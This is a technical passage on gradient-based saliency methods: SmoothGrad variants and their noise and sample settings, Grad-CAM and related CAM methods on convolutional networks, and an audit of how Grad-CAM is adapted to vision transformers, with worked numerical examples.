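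Agarwal and colleagues tested convergence on small networks with ten units in each hidden layer and between 2 and 15 input features. At σ = 1, SmoothGrad and the linear fit agreed closely by about 100 samples, and the difference between SmoothGrad maps of neighbouring inputs stopped growing at around 200. On company bankruptcy data, convergence was faster at smaller noise levels, and slower for a network with 86% accuracy than for one with 96%. These counts may not hold for an image classifier, which may have 150,000 inputs and a score that changes much less smoothly with the input.

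They also prove that the exact smoothed gradient changes only gradually from one input to the next, at a rate limited by the size of the largest gradient divided by σ. SmoothGrad therefore does smooth the gradient in the ordinary sense of the word, although *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) has a section headed "SmoothGrad Does Not Make Gradient Smooth". That paper writes SmoothGrad as the vanilla gradient plus a series of corrections from higher derivatives, which for one feature is f′ + (σ²/2)f‴ + (σ⁴/8)f⁽⁵⁾ and so on. The series requires a function with many derivatives, but a ReLU network has kinks. In the example above, every derivative at x = 2 is zero, so the series gives 0 instead of 0.023 or 0.159.

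Unlike Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad doesn't satisfy completeness. The function rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but multiplying the smoothed gradient by the distance of 2 gives 0.046 for σ = 0.5 and 0.317 for σ = 1. The smoothed gradient describes the slope around the input, so attributions based on it need not add up to the rise from a distant baseline. SmoothGrad therefore has no completeness gap that a user could check to see whether n is too low.

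### Absolute values, squares and variances

Several variants of SmoothGrad apply a different operation to the same n gradients. The table shows their exact values for two functions. The first is 3x, whose slope is always 3. The second is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is V-shaped with its corner at 0. For an input of 0, half the noisy copies fall where the slope is 1 and half where it is −1.

| What the method computes | 3x | V shape at its corner |
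|---|---|---|
| Average of signed gradients | 3 | 0 |
| Average of absolute gradients | 3 | 1 |
| Average of squared gradients | 9 | 1 |
| Variance of the gradients | 0 | 1 |
| Square of the signed average | 9 | 0 |

At the corner, the signed gradients average to zero because the blurred V is flat there, although moving the feature in either direction raises the score. Absolute and squared gradients can't cancel, so their averages give the feature a nonzero value. But they don't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the score, and they keep the random-looking fluctuations that SmoothGrad was meant to average out.

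The variance version is called VarGrad. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives its formula as the average squared distance of each copy's gradient from the SmoothGrad value, so it measures how much the gradient varies across the copies. A feature with a constant slope gets zero however important it is, as the first column shows. The squared version combines SmoothGrad and VarGrad, because the average of the squared gradients equals the square of their signed average plus their variance.

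Papers use the names of SmoothGrad variants inconsistently. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, use "SmoothGrad-Squared" for the average of the squares. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses almost the same name for the square of the average, which ranks features exactly as the absolute value of ordinary SmoothGrad does. At the corner of the V, the average of the squares is 1 and the square of the average is 0. The name "SmoothGrad" is also ambiguous, since Sarpong and Commey's main formula for it averages absolute values, while the 2017 formula takes no absolute values.

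How the sampled maps are combined can matter more than how many there are. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps, took far more computation than a single map and was no better, and sometimes worse. In the same tests, averaging the squared maps or taking their variance helped greatly. The paper does not establish why.

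### The advice of 2017

Smilkov and colleagues recommended a noise level of 10% to 20% of the input's value range and found little visible change in the maps above 50 samples. They judged both by eye. For the noise level, they compared Inception v3 maps of five gazelle photographs, using 50 samples per map. For the sample count, they compared maps at 10% noise. They acknowledged that measuring a map's quality was an unsolved problem and that the best noise level depended on the image.

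A heatmap that shows no visible change above 50 samples may be enough for an illustration, but the values or ranking of individual pixels, which a deletion test uses, may still be changing. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, shows that the noise level σ changes the map substantially and warns that choosing it by eye is prone to confirmation bias. Someone who expects the network to rely on the gazelle will prefer a σ that highlights it, even if the network relied on the grass.

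Later papers still use similar settings. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* used 50 samples and 15% noise, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used 50 samples and 10% noise. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 20 samples and σ = 0.1.

Noise given as a percentage of the pixel range is easy to confuse with a plain value of σ. If pixels run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 is 10% noise, but many ImageNet networks receive rescaled pixels that run from about −2.12 to 2.64, which makes σ = 0.1 about 2% noise. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) takes the range from the lowest and highest values in each image, so a low-contrast photograph gets less noise than it would if the range came from the whole dataset.

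### Keeping the noise inside the pixel range

Adding noise to a white pixel pushes its value above the valid maximum about half the time. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often noisy values leave the valid range. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 samples and 20% noise, 12.62% of pixel values fell outside it, including some in every photograph. They argue that gradients at these out-of-range inputs leave noise in the map that no number of samples can remove.

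Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level:

σᵢ = dᵢ / (√2 × erfinv((1 + c)/2))

where dᵢ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is the share of noisy values that should stay inside. They recommend c = 0.95, which makes σᵢ about dᵢ/2.24. (This is stricter than they intended. The formula keeps at least 97.5% of values inside.) A mid-grey pixel gets noise of about 22% of the range, a pixel a tenth of the way up gets about 4.5%, and a pure black or white pixel gets none. The gradient for a black pixel still varies between copies, because its neighbours change.

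AdaptGrad's maps look cleaner in the examples that Zhou and colleagues show. They also report higher sparseness, a measure of how strongly a map concentrates its values in a few pixels. On VGG16, sparseness was 0.542 for the vanilla gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad, and the order was the same on two other networks. But a sparse map can highlight the wrong pixels, and their four measures don't include deletion or insertion. They acknowledge that such measures assess an explanation only indirectly.

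AdaptGrad also adds less noise on average in this comparison. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, its average noise level would be about 11%, compared with 20% for SmoothGrad. Part of the improvement could come from less noise alone, and comparing AdaptGrad with ordinary SmoothGrad at about 11% would help to show how much.

The edge of the range may not be the right limit for the noise either, because a photograph covered in static is unlike anything in the training data even if every pixel value is valid. The noise levels also depend on the image, so each image's map is the gradient of a differently blurred model, which complicates comparisons between images. Zhou and colleagues concede that c remains an empirical choice, so AdaptGrad replaces one setting with another.

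### Choosing σ from the network's response

Mehrpanah and colleagues treat σ as a filter setting. They describe how the class score rises and falls with a single pixel's value as a sum of slow and fast waves. Taking the gradient enlarges fast waves because they are steep. Averaging over noisy copies shrinks fast waves most, because the copies fall on both rising and falling slopes, which cancel out. Together, these effects favour waves in a middle band, and a larger σ moves that band towards slower waves.

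In the function sin(x₁) + sin(4x₂), for example, both features move the score up and down by the same amount, but the second does so four times as fast. At (0, 0), the vanilla gradient is 1 for the first feature and 4 for the second. With σ = 0.25, the exact smoothed gradients are 0.97 and 2.43. With σ = 0.5, they are 0.88 and 0.54, so the first feature now ranks higher. The order switches at σ ≈ 0.43. Reporting a single σ therefore means choosing, perhaps unknowingly, which kind of feature ranks higher. Signs can also change. Mehrpanah and colleagues show photographs in which some pixels switch between positive and negative as the noise increases.

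A proposed two-stage procedure for choosing σ first finds the largest noise level worth considering. It increases the noise and tracks the classifier's predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy should keep rising as noise obscures the image. For a ResNet-50 network, it stopped rising on food photographs, and on ImageNet it rose and then fell, meaning that the network grew more confident as noise hid more of the photograph. The procedure sets the maximum noise level just before entropy stops rising.

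The second stage picks the σ below the maximum at which the filter's band most closely matches the network's own mix of waves, as measured by cosine similarity. In practice this means computing the average squared gradient at each candidate σ, multiplying it by σ to the power 5/2, and choosing the σ with the highest result. This can be done for a whole dataset, one image or even one pixel. The second stage also blends the image with the noise instead of adding noise on top, so that the overall scale of the input doesn't grow with σ.

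The formula for squared gradients behind the second stage wrongly predicts that noise suppresses fast waves as it does in the signed average. Squared gradients are never negative, so they can't cancel when averaged. In the sine example with σ = 0.5, the average squared gradient is 0.80 for the slow feature and 8.0 for the fast one, so the fast feature still dominates. The procedure is therefore better judged by its results than by its derivation.

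Picking σ for each image gave mixed results when SmoothGrad-Squared was tested on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With a vision transformer, insertion improved from 0.375 at the usual 10% noise to 0.412, and deletion improved from 0.209 to 0.170 (lower is better for deletion). With ResNet-50, deletion worsened from 0.157 to 0.187. Averaging over all noise levels up to the maximum, which avoids having to pick one, also improved deletion on the transformer, to 0.149, and worsened it on ResNet-50, to 0.169. An automatic rule does still prevent people from picking the σ whose map they like best.

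### When to stop sampling

Once σ is fixed, the number of samples needed can be estimated from the samples themselves. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept sampling until their estimates changed by less than 0.005, which took 256 samples per image on average. This is better than using the same count for every image, but a small change doesn't guarantee a small error. With n samples, the change from each new one shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the error shrinks only as 1/√n. For example, if a gradient is 0 or 1 with equal probability, no single sample can change the average by 0.005 once n is above 200, but the standard error at that point is still about 0.035.

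A more direct rule uses the standard error. The program keeps two running totals for each feature, the sum of its gradients and the sum of their squares. After each batch, it computes the standard deviation of the gradients, divides it by √n, and stops when the result is small enough. A reasonable target is a fixed share, such as 5%, of the typical size of the values in the map. If only the ranking matters, the standard error should be small compared with the gap between the values of the features being ranked. The squared standard deviation is VarGrad, so the VarGrad map shows which pixels need the most samples.

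The other approach is to split the samples into two independent halves, make a map from each, and compare them. The measure of similarity should suit how the map will be used. It could be the correlation between all pixel values or the overlap between the top 5% of pixels. The final map is the average of the two halves, so the check needs no extra gradients. If the halves have a correlation of r across pixels, the correlation between their average and the exact smoothed map is about √(2r/(1 + r)). A correlation of 0.8 between the halves corresponds to about 0.94 for the final map. The two halves need different random numbers, because reusing the seed would make them identical.

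Both rules can fail when the important gradients are rare. In the ReLU example with σ = 0.5, 32% of runs with 50 samples contain only zero gradients. In those runs, the estimated standard error is zero and the two halves agree perfectly, but the answer is wrong. It takes about 130 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a non-zero gradient. A minimum sample count is a sensible precaution, although a gradient that stays exactly constant over many noisy copies should be less common in a deep network, where noise switches many units on and off.

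Neither rule helps to choose σ. With enough samples, the halves will agree at any noise level, including one at which the network can no longer recognise the image.

### Combining SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients

The same averaging works with other attribution methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines SmoothGrad for any base method as the average of the maps made from noisy copies of the input, and VarGrad as their variance. Smilkov and colleagues found that averaging made Integrated Gradients maps look more coherent.

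Combining SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients takes n × m gradient evaluations, because each of the n noisy copies needs its own path with m steps. Fifty copies need 2,500 evaluations with 50 steps each and 15,000 with 300. More steps won't reduce the random error from having few copies, and the error that every path shares from having too few steps remains however many copies are averaged.

To divide the budget, one can apply the two checks for Integrated Gradients (the completeness gap and doubling m) to a few noisy copies to find a sufficient m, then use the rest for more copies. With a fixed baseline, the averaged map adds up to the blurred model's score minus the baseline's score, which isn't quite the original difference. In the ReLU example with baseline 0, the total is 0.996 for σ = 0.5 and 0.917 for σ = 1, instead of 1.

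The program can also estimate the same average with less computation by taking one gradient per noisy copy at a random position on the path, instead of m gradients along it, much as Expected Gradients does with random baselines. This takes n gradient evaluations in total. Each copy's estimate is noisier, so n has to be larger, but the standard-error and split-half rules still apply.

A library's default settings can differ between versions, and users may not notice, so a paper should state the values it used. Anyone who relies on the defaults should look up the sample count, whether the noise level is a share of the range or a plain standard deviation, and whether the code averages signed, absolute or squared gradients. The code can also contain errors. Alber's printed example of Integrated Gradients adds up 32 gradients without dividing by 32, so every attribution is 32 times too large.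 The error doesn't show in a rescaled heatmap, but a completeness check would reveal it.

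## Grad-CAM on convolutional networks

Grad-CAM takes the gradient once, at a layer inside the network, and combines it with that layer's feature maps. It uses neither a path nor noisy copies of the input. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) recommended the last convolutional layers, which are the last to record where in the image a pattern is. Fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, lose the positions.

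### The algorithm

The user chooses a class and a target layer. Let S be the class score before the softmax, Aᵏᵢⱼ the activation of channel k at row i and column j, and Z the number of positions in the grid.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the target layer's feature maps.
2. Run one backward pass from S to the target layer. This gives a gradient for every activation, ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Average each channel's gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
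4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up, and set negative results to zero: Lᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ).
5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values.

For example, a layer might have two channels, each a 2×2 grid. Read row by row, the first has activations 3, 1, 0, 0 and an average gradient of 0.5, and the second has activations 0, 1, 2, 0 and an average gradient of −0.25. Weighting each channel by its average gradient and adding them gives 1.5, 0.25, −0.5, 0, and the ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that negative positions probably belong to other classes. When they left out the ReLU, their object localization error rose from 59.7% to 75.0%.

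The last step adds no information about the network. A 7×7 map has only 49 values, and the smooth outlines in the 224×224 picture come from the interpolation. The choice of interpolation method can still change a faithfulness score. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared bilinear interpolation with copying each value into a square block in *Winsor-CAM*. For maps from the last layer of VGG16, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.291 with bilinear interpolation and 0.245 with blocks. For ResNet-50, bilinear interpolation did better, with a score of 0.320 against 0.352 for blocks.

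Grad-CAM has no step count or sample count because the average in step 3 runs over positions in the grid. The layer determines the number of positions, and one backward pass computes all their gradients. Grad-CAM also uses no randomness, so the same image always gives the same map. But saturation after the target layer can still leave the map blank, as it does with the vanilla gradient, and Grad-CAM has no path along which to sample more points.

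### How it reduces to CAM

Grad-CAM generalises Class Activation Mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2016. CAM requires a network that averages each of its final feature maps into a single number (global average pooling) and then applies one linear layer. The class score of such a network is

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ + b

Changing the order of the sums gives S = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ) + b. The part in brackets is the CAM map, which gives each position's contribution to the score, up to the factor 1/Z.

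For the same network, the derivative of S with respect to Aᵏᵢⱼ is wₖ/Z at every position, so the average Grad-CAM takes over positions is also wₖ/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by Z, and rescaling the picture removes that factor. The values in this pre-ReLU map add up to S − b, which is a form of completeness at the target layer.

ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*). VGG-16 has several fully connected layers instead, so CAM's users had to replace them and retrain the network, which raised its ImageNet classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM works on the original network without these changes.

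### What the method assumes

Grad-CAM assumes that each position in the feature map corresponds to the same place in the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this "a huge leap of trust" but considers it roughly justified, because each convolutional filter only covers neighbouring positions. After many layers, however, a single cell may depend on a large part of the image. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) write that Grad-CAM at the last layer treats all earlier layers as preprocessing and explains only the small remainder of the network. This is easier than tracing the score back to pixels, which matters when comparing Grad-CAM's maps with those of other methods.

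By giving each channel a single weight, Grad-CAM also assumes that the channel affects the class score in the same way wherever it is active. Convolution ensures that a channel's filter detects the same pattern everywhere, but the layers after the target layer may use that pattern differently at different positions. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position, so a patch of blue could raise the "beach" score at the top of the picture and lower it at the bottom. The assumption holds exactly when global average pooling directly follows the target layer.

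*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) describes Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients as a projection onto a pattern that is uniform across the grid. The average is the single weight per channel that minimizes squared error against the real gradients, but it can still fit them poorly. Vision transformers need separate treatment because their attention layers mix information between distant patches.

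### The results of 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether Grad-CAM could locate objects in ImageNet photographs. They kept the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. An answer was correct only if both the class and the box were right. The error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, 57.2% for CAM on the retrained version, and 61.1% for the vanilla gradient with an added segmentation step. When any of the network's top five classes could count, the error was 45.1% for CAM and 46.4% for Grad-CAM.

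Grad-CAM's narrow lead on the single top class came from its better classifier. Among correctly classified images, the box was wrong for about 37.5% with Grad-CAM and 35.7% with CAM. Grad-CAM's practical advantage was doing about as well without retraining the network.

In two further studies, online workers judged the visualisations. In one, 43 workers saw a visualisation for one of two objects in a photograph and had to say which object it depicted. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with Guided Backpropagation, an older method that changes how gradients pass through ReLUs. In the other, 54 workers compared visualisations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 for images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided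 Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail, so neither tested Grad-CAM alone. The second study measured people's impressions of the two networks, and those impressions can be right even if the maps misrepresent what the networks used.

Grad-CAM maps for a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

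### When averaging erases the evidence

Suppose the target layer has one channel on a 2×2 grid, with activations 2, 0, 0, 2 and gradients 1, 0, 0, −1. The average gradient is (1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by zero and the map is blank. But if a single fully connected layer follows, the top left actually contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the score and the bottom right contributes 2 × (−1) = −2, because the same pattern raises the class score in one position and lowers it in the other.

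Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, keeps each position's own gradient and multiplies before adding up:

Lᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) × Aᵏᵢⱼ

In the example this gives 2, 0, 0, −2, and a final ReLU keeps only the 2. For any network that ends in a single fully connected layer, the gradients at the last convolutional layer are the fully connected layer's weights. The HiResCAM values before the ReLU therefore add up to the score minus its constant term. With global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every position, and HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM agree.

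HiResCAM's guarantee covers positions in the feature map, not pixels, so reading the heatmap over the image still means assuming that each position reflects the pixels at the same place. The guarantee also fails if several nonlinear layers follow the target layer. In that case, HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to the feature map, and it has the same weakness under saturation.

To make Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. They measured the distance between each Grad-CAM map and the correct contributions. The distance was never zero and varied about fourfold or more between classes. HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction, so the comparison measures the size of Grad-CAM's error and is not an independent test of the two methods. They also show chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart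 and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) objected in *Grad-CAM++* that the average also favours large objects. In their example, three channels respond to different parts of an image and are active in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells. The activation and the gradient are both 1 in each active cell. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest region gets less than a seventh of the value of the largest. This could make one of several dogs in a photograph fade from the map.

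Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and replaces the plain average with a weighted sum. Write g for the gradient of S at a position. The coefficient for that position, in the form that most software uses, simplifies to

1 / (2 + g × Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

In the example, this gives the three channels weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much closer together. But the correction works only when the gradients are large. If they are 0.01 instead of 1, the weights are about 0.070, 0.020 and 0.010, and the smallest region fades almost as much as before.

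Real gradients appear to be in the second range. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed the coefficients on VGG16 for 10,000 photographs and found that they cluster around ½. A constant coefficient disappears when the map is rescaled, which leaves ordinary Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. They also found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants while differentiating. This is like solving ax = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that a = 2x. The denominator can also come close to zero, so a few coefficients exceeded a million in magnitude.

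LayerCAM (Jiang and colleagues, 2021) also drops negative gradients but otherwise works position by position, like HiResCAM. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues explain in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) that this lets it collect fine detail from earlier layers. The table shows all the methods applied to the channel with activations 2, 0, 0, 2 and gradients 1, 0, 0, −1.

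| Method | What multiplies each activation | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient (0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | Average of positive gradients (¼) | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients (⅙) | 0.33, 0, 0, 0.33 |
| LayerCAM | Gradient at that position, if positive | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| HiResCAM | Gradient at that position | 2, 0, 0, −2 before the ReLU |

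Grad-CAM++ fills in the blank map, but it highlights the bottom right as strongly as the top left, even though the pattern at the bottom right lowers the score. LayerCAM and HiResCAM give the same map here after the ReLU, but they can differ when there are more channels. If a second channel contributed −3 at the top left, HiResCAM would compute 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU would set to 0, while LayerCAM would still give 2 because it discards the −3 before adding.

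Lerma and Lucas also found programs that use only positive gradients but still call the method Grad-CAM. If a paper names the method without giving the formula, readers may therefore not know which row of the table it used.

### The case for keeping the average

Averaging tends to spread the map over more of the object, which is useful for outlining it. When Draelos and Carin turned maps into outlines on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, Grad-CAM's outlines overlapped the real objects slightly better than HiResCAM's (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet). Online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps mostly found Grad-CAM's bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin argue that these results don't make Grad-CAM the better explanation, because a network may not have relied on the whole object.

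Averaging might also suppress noise in the individual gradients, as it does in SmoothGrad, but there is little evidence for this. When Selvaraju and colleagues used each channel's largest gradient instead of the average, the localisation error rose only from 59.7% to 60.0%.

HiResCAM is better than Grad-CAM for explaining the score of a network with one fully connected layer after its last feature maps. If the network uses global average pooling, the two methods are equally good. With several layers after the target layer, neither method is guaranteed to explain the score accurately, and the argument for HiResCAM is weaker.

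### Which class score to use

Selvaraju and colleagues used the score before the softmax, but Lerma and Lucas found programs that use the probability after it. With the probability, Grad-CAM shows what favoured a class over the alternatives, rather than what supported that class. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only classes, and a "fur" channel raises both scores equally. Fur gets a positive weight if Grad-CAM uses the cat score, but a weight of zero if it uses the cat probability, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

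With more classes, the gradient of a class's probability p is p times the difference between the gradient of that class's score and the probability-weighted average of the score gradients of all classes. When the network is almost certain of the class, this difference is close to zero everywhere. Rescaling the map hides how small the values are, but it may make rounding errors visible.

### Which layer to use

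Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse at earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, even though those layers have finer grids. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers and much more between neighbouring layers with different grid sizes.

Grad-CAM maps from early layers are sharp but not very specific to the class, partly because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight. For example, an early channel might detect vertical edges on both a cat's ear and the sofa behind it. Only the edges on the ear are evidence for a cat, but Grad-CAM has to give both the same weight.

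Combining layers as a compromise often fails with ordinary Grad-CAM. Wall and colleagues averaged the maps from all convolutional layers of six networks and measured their overlap with the objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. Compared with using the last layer alone, averaging increased the overlap only for DenseNet121, from 0.390 to 0.428. It reduced the overlap for the other five, with the largest drop in EfficientNet-B0, from 0.398 to 0.280.

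The paper's own method, Winsor-CAM, weights the layers by importance and caps the largest weights at a level the user sets. Its headline overlap of 0.468 on DenseNet121 comes from picking the best cap for each image using the object's annotation, which a user would not have. The best single cap for all images gave 0.445.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose choosing the layer by the size of the target. A target that fills a fraction ρ of the image covers about ρ × Z cells, where Z is the number of cells in the layer's grid. They recommend adding a finer layer if the target covers fewer than about four cells. Four cells are 8% of the image on a 7×7 grid, 2% on a 14×14 grid and 0.5% on a 28×28 grid. Their geometric argument supports only a looser limit, since a square target one cell wide always covers the centre of some cell, but their measurements put the changeover between 3.3 and 4.5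 cells.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested the rule on brain scans, using a network with an 8×8 final grid. Pituitary tumours covered 0.9 cells on average, and the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of cases. Size doesn't fully explain the misses, because gliomas and meningiomas covered similar areas, 2.5 and 3.0 cells, yet the highest point fell inside the tumour in 9.4% of glioma cases and 46.9% of meningioma cases. The researchers suspect that the network recognises gliomas partly by changes in the surrounding tissue, in which case a map that misses the tumour could be correct.

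Adding a 30×30 layer helped only when the weights could vary by position. With a method closely related to Grad-CAM that uses one weight per channel, the hit rate over all tumours fell from 20.5% to 18.7%. With the paper's own method, which keeps the few strongest spatial patterns in the gradients, the hit rate rose from 25.8% to 43.3%. On everyday photographs, the gain from the extra layer was 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest.

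"The last convolutional layer" can mean the layer's output before or after its activation function, and the choice can change the map. The networks in this study end in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should have given the same maps at that layer. They differed because the researchers used the output before the activation function, whose slope varies from cell to cell.

*CASE* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity in DenseNet-201. Maps from the last convolution differed clearly between classes, but results from the normalisation step after the last block were less consistent. The last convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that the classifier uses, so its maps may differ between classes and still omit most of the evidence. Papers that use Grad-CAM should therefore give the layer's exact name in the code and state whether they took its output before or after the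 activation function.

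## Grad-CAM on vision transformers: an audit of 175 papers

Grad-CAM needs a layer in which every channel is a grid of image positions. Vision transformers have no such layer, but researchers often run Grad-CAM on these models anyway. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that did this or something close to it. Of these, 101 cited only methods made for convolutional networks, and the formulas for those methods don't specify what to compute on a transformer.

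### What could replace the feature map

In ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, each of the 197 tokens (196 patch tokens and a class token) is a list of 768 numbers, or features. The tokens pass through 12 blocks with the same structure. A block rescales each token's features (layer normalisation), mixes information between tokens (attention), and adds the result to the tokens it received. It then normalises these updated tokens, runs a small network called an MLP on each one separately, and adds the MLP's output to the updated tokens as they were before normalisation.

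In the attention step, the network computes three shorter lists of numbers from each token, called its query, key and value. It compares each token's query with every token's key and converts the results into shares that add up to one. Each token then receives a mixture of all the values, weighted by its shares. The shares form a 197-by-197 attention matrix, with one row per receiving token. Twelve attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrix.

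Wall and colleagues identify six places in a transformer block where Grad-CAM could be applied. The last column of the table applies to networks whose classifier uses only the class token.

| Place in the block | Contents in ViT-B/16 | Gradients for patch tokens in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| First normalisation | 768 features per token | Not zero |
| Attention matrix | 197×197 shares per head | Zero except in the class token's row |
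| Output of each head | 64 features per token and head | Zero |
| Second normalisation | 768 features per token | Zero |
| MLP output | 768 features per token | Zero |
| Block output | 768 features per token | Zero |

With token features, the 768 features serve as the channels. The program drops the class token before it arranges the patch tokens in a grid. Some networks have other tokens to drop, such as the distillation token in DeiT.

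The grid is meaningful only if each token still represents its own patch, but attention can mix in information from distant patches as early as the first block. Each block adds to its tokens instead of replacing them, so a token can keep some information about its own patch, though Wall and colleagues expect this link to weaken with depth.

### Two ways to compute the weights

Write y for the class score and Fᵢₖ for feature k of token i, where token 1 is the class token and tokens 2 to N are the patches. Grad-CAM needs one weight per feature. One option is to average the gradients over the patch tokens:

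αₖ = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ ∂y/∂Fᵢₖ, for i = 2 to N

The other is to use the class token's gradient alone:

αₖ = ∂y/∂F₁ₖ

With either set of weights, the value for patch i is Lᵢ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Fᵢₖ).

Patch averaging is closer to the original Grad-CAM. Class-token weighting finds the features that would raise the score if they were stronger in the class token, and highlights patches that have the same features. This assumes that a feature means the same thing in the class token as in a patch, which training doesn't guarantee.

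The two options can rank patches differently. Suppose patch A has features (3, 1) and patch B has (1, 3). If the class token's gradient is (1, −1), class-token weighting gives A a value of 2 and B a value of −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the patch gradients average (0.2, 0.4), patch averaging gives A a value of 1.0 and B a value of 1.4.

### Why the last layer can go blank

In a standard vision transformer, the classifier uses only the final class token. After the last attention step, the network processes each token separately, so changing a patch token can no longer affect the class token or the score. The patch gradients at that point are therefore exactly zero, as are the averaged weights, and the map is blank even though the patches affected the prediction through earlier steps.

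Targeting the first normalisation layer of the last block solves the problem, because the patch tokens still feed into the class token through attention after that point. *cam visualization*, the heatmap tool guide for the image-classification library MMPretrain, uses this layer in its ViT example and warns against using the last attention block's output.

pytorch_grad_cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a tutorial for a popular Grad-CAM library, is less consistent. It generally recommends the latest layer before the pooling or classifier, which would give zero patch gradients on a standard ViT. Its own ViT example avoids this by using the output of the second-to-last block.

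Including the class token in the average can hide the problem. The weights after the last attention step are then the class token's gradient divided by 197. Rescaling the map for display removes that factor, so the picture is identical to the one from class-token weighting. Someone could describe the map as patch-averaged without noticing that the patches contributed nothing to the weights.

### Attention heads and words

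Methods that work on separate heads also need a rule for combining their values. Suppose two heads give patch A values of 3 and −2, and give patch B values of 1 and 1. Adding the values before the ReLU gives 1 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks higher. Applying the ReLU to each head's value before adding gives 3 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks higher.

Wall and colleagues found 13 distinct adaptations of Grad-CAM described in enough detail to analyse. Six work on token features and seven on attention matrices. For a classifier, an attention-based method typically takes the class token's row, which has one attention weight for each patch.

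Vision-language models add another choice. Many of them use cross-attention, in which the queries come from the words and the keys and values come from the image. Each row of the attention matrix belongs to a word and each column to an image patch. Later steps in the cross-attention block have one token per word, so their tokens don't form an image grid. Only the attention matrix and the normalised image tokens before it have image positions.

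In *Plug-and-Play VQA* (2022), Tiong and colleagues score patch i by how much it contributes to s, the similarity between image and text:

relevance of patch i = (1/H) × Σⱼ Σₕ max(0, ∂s/∂Aⱼᵢ) × Aⱼᵢ

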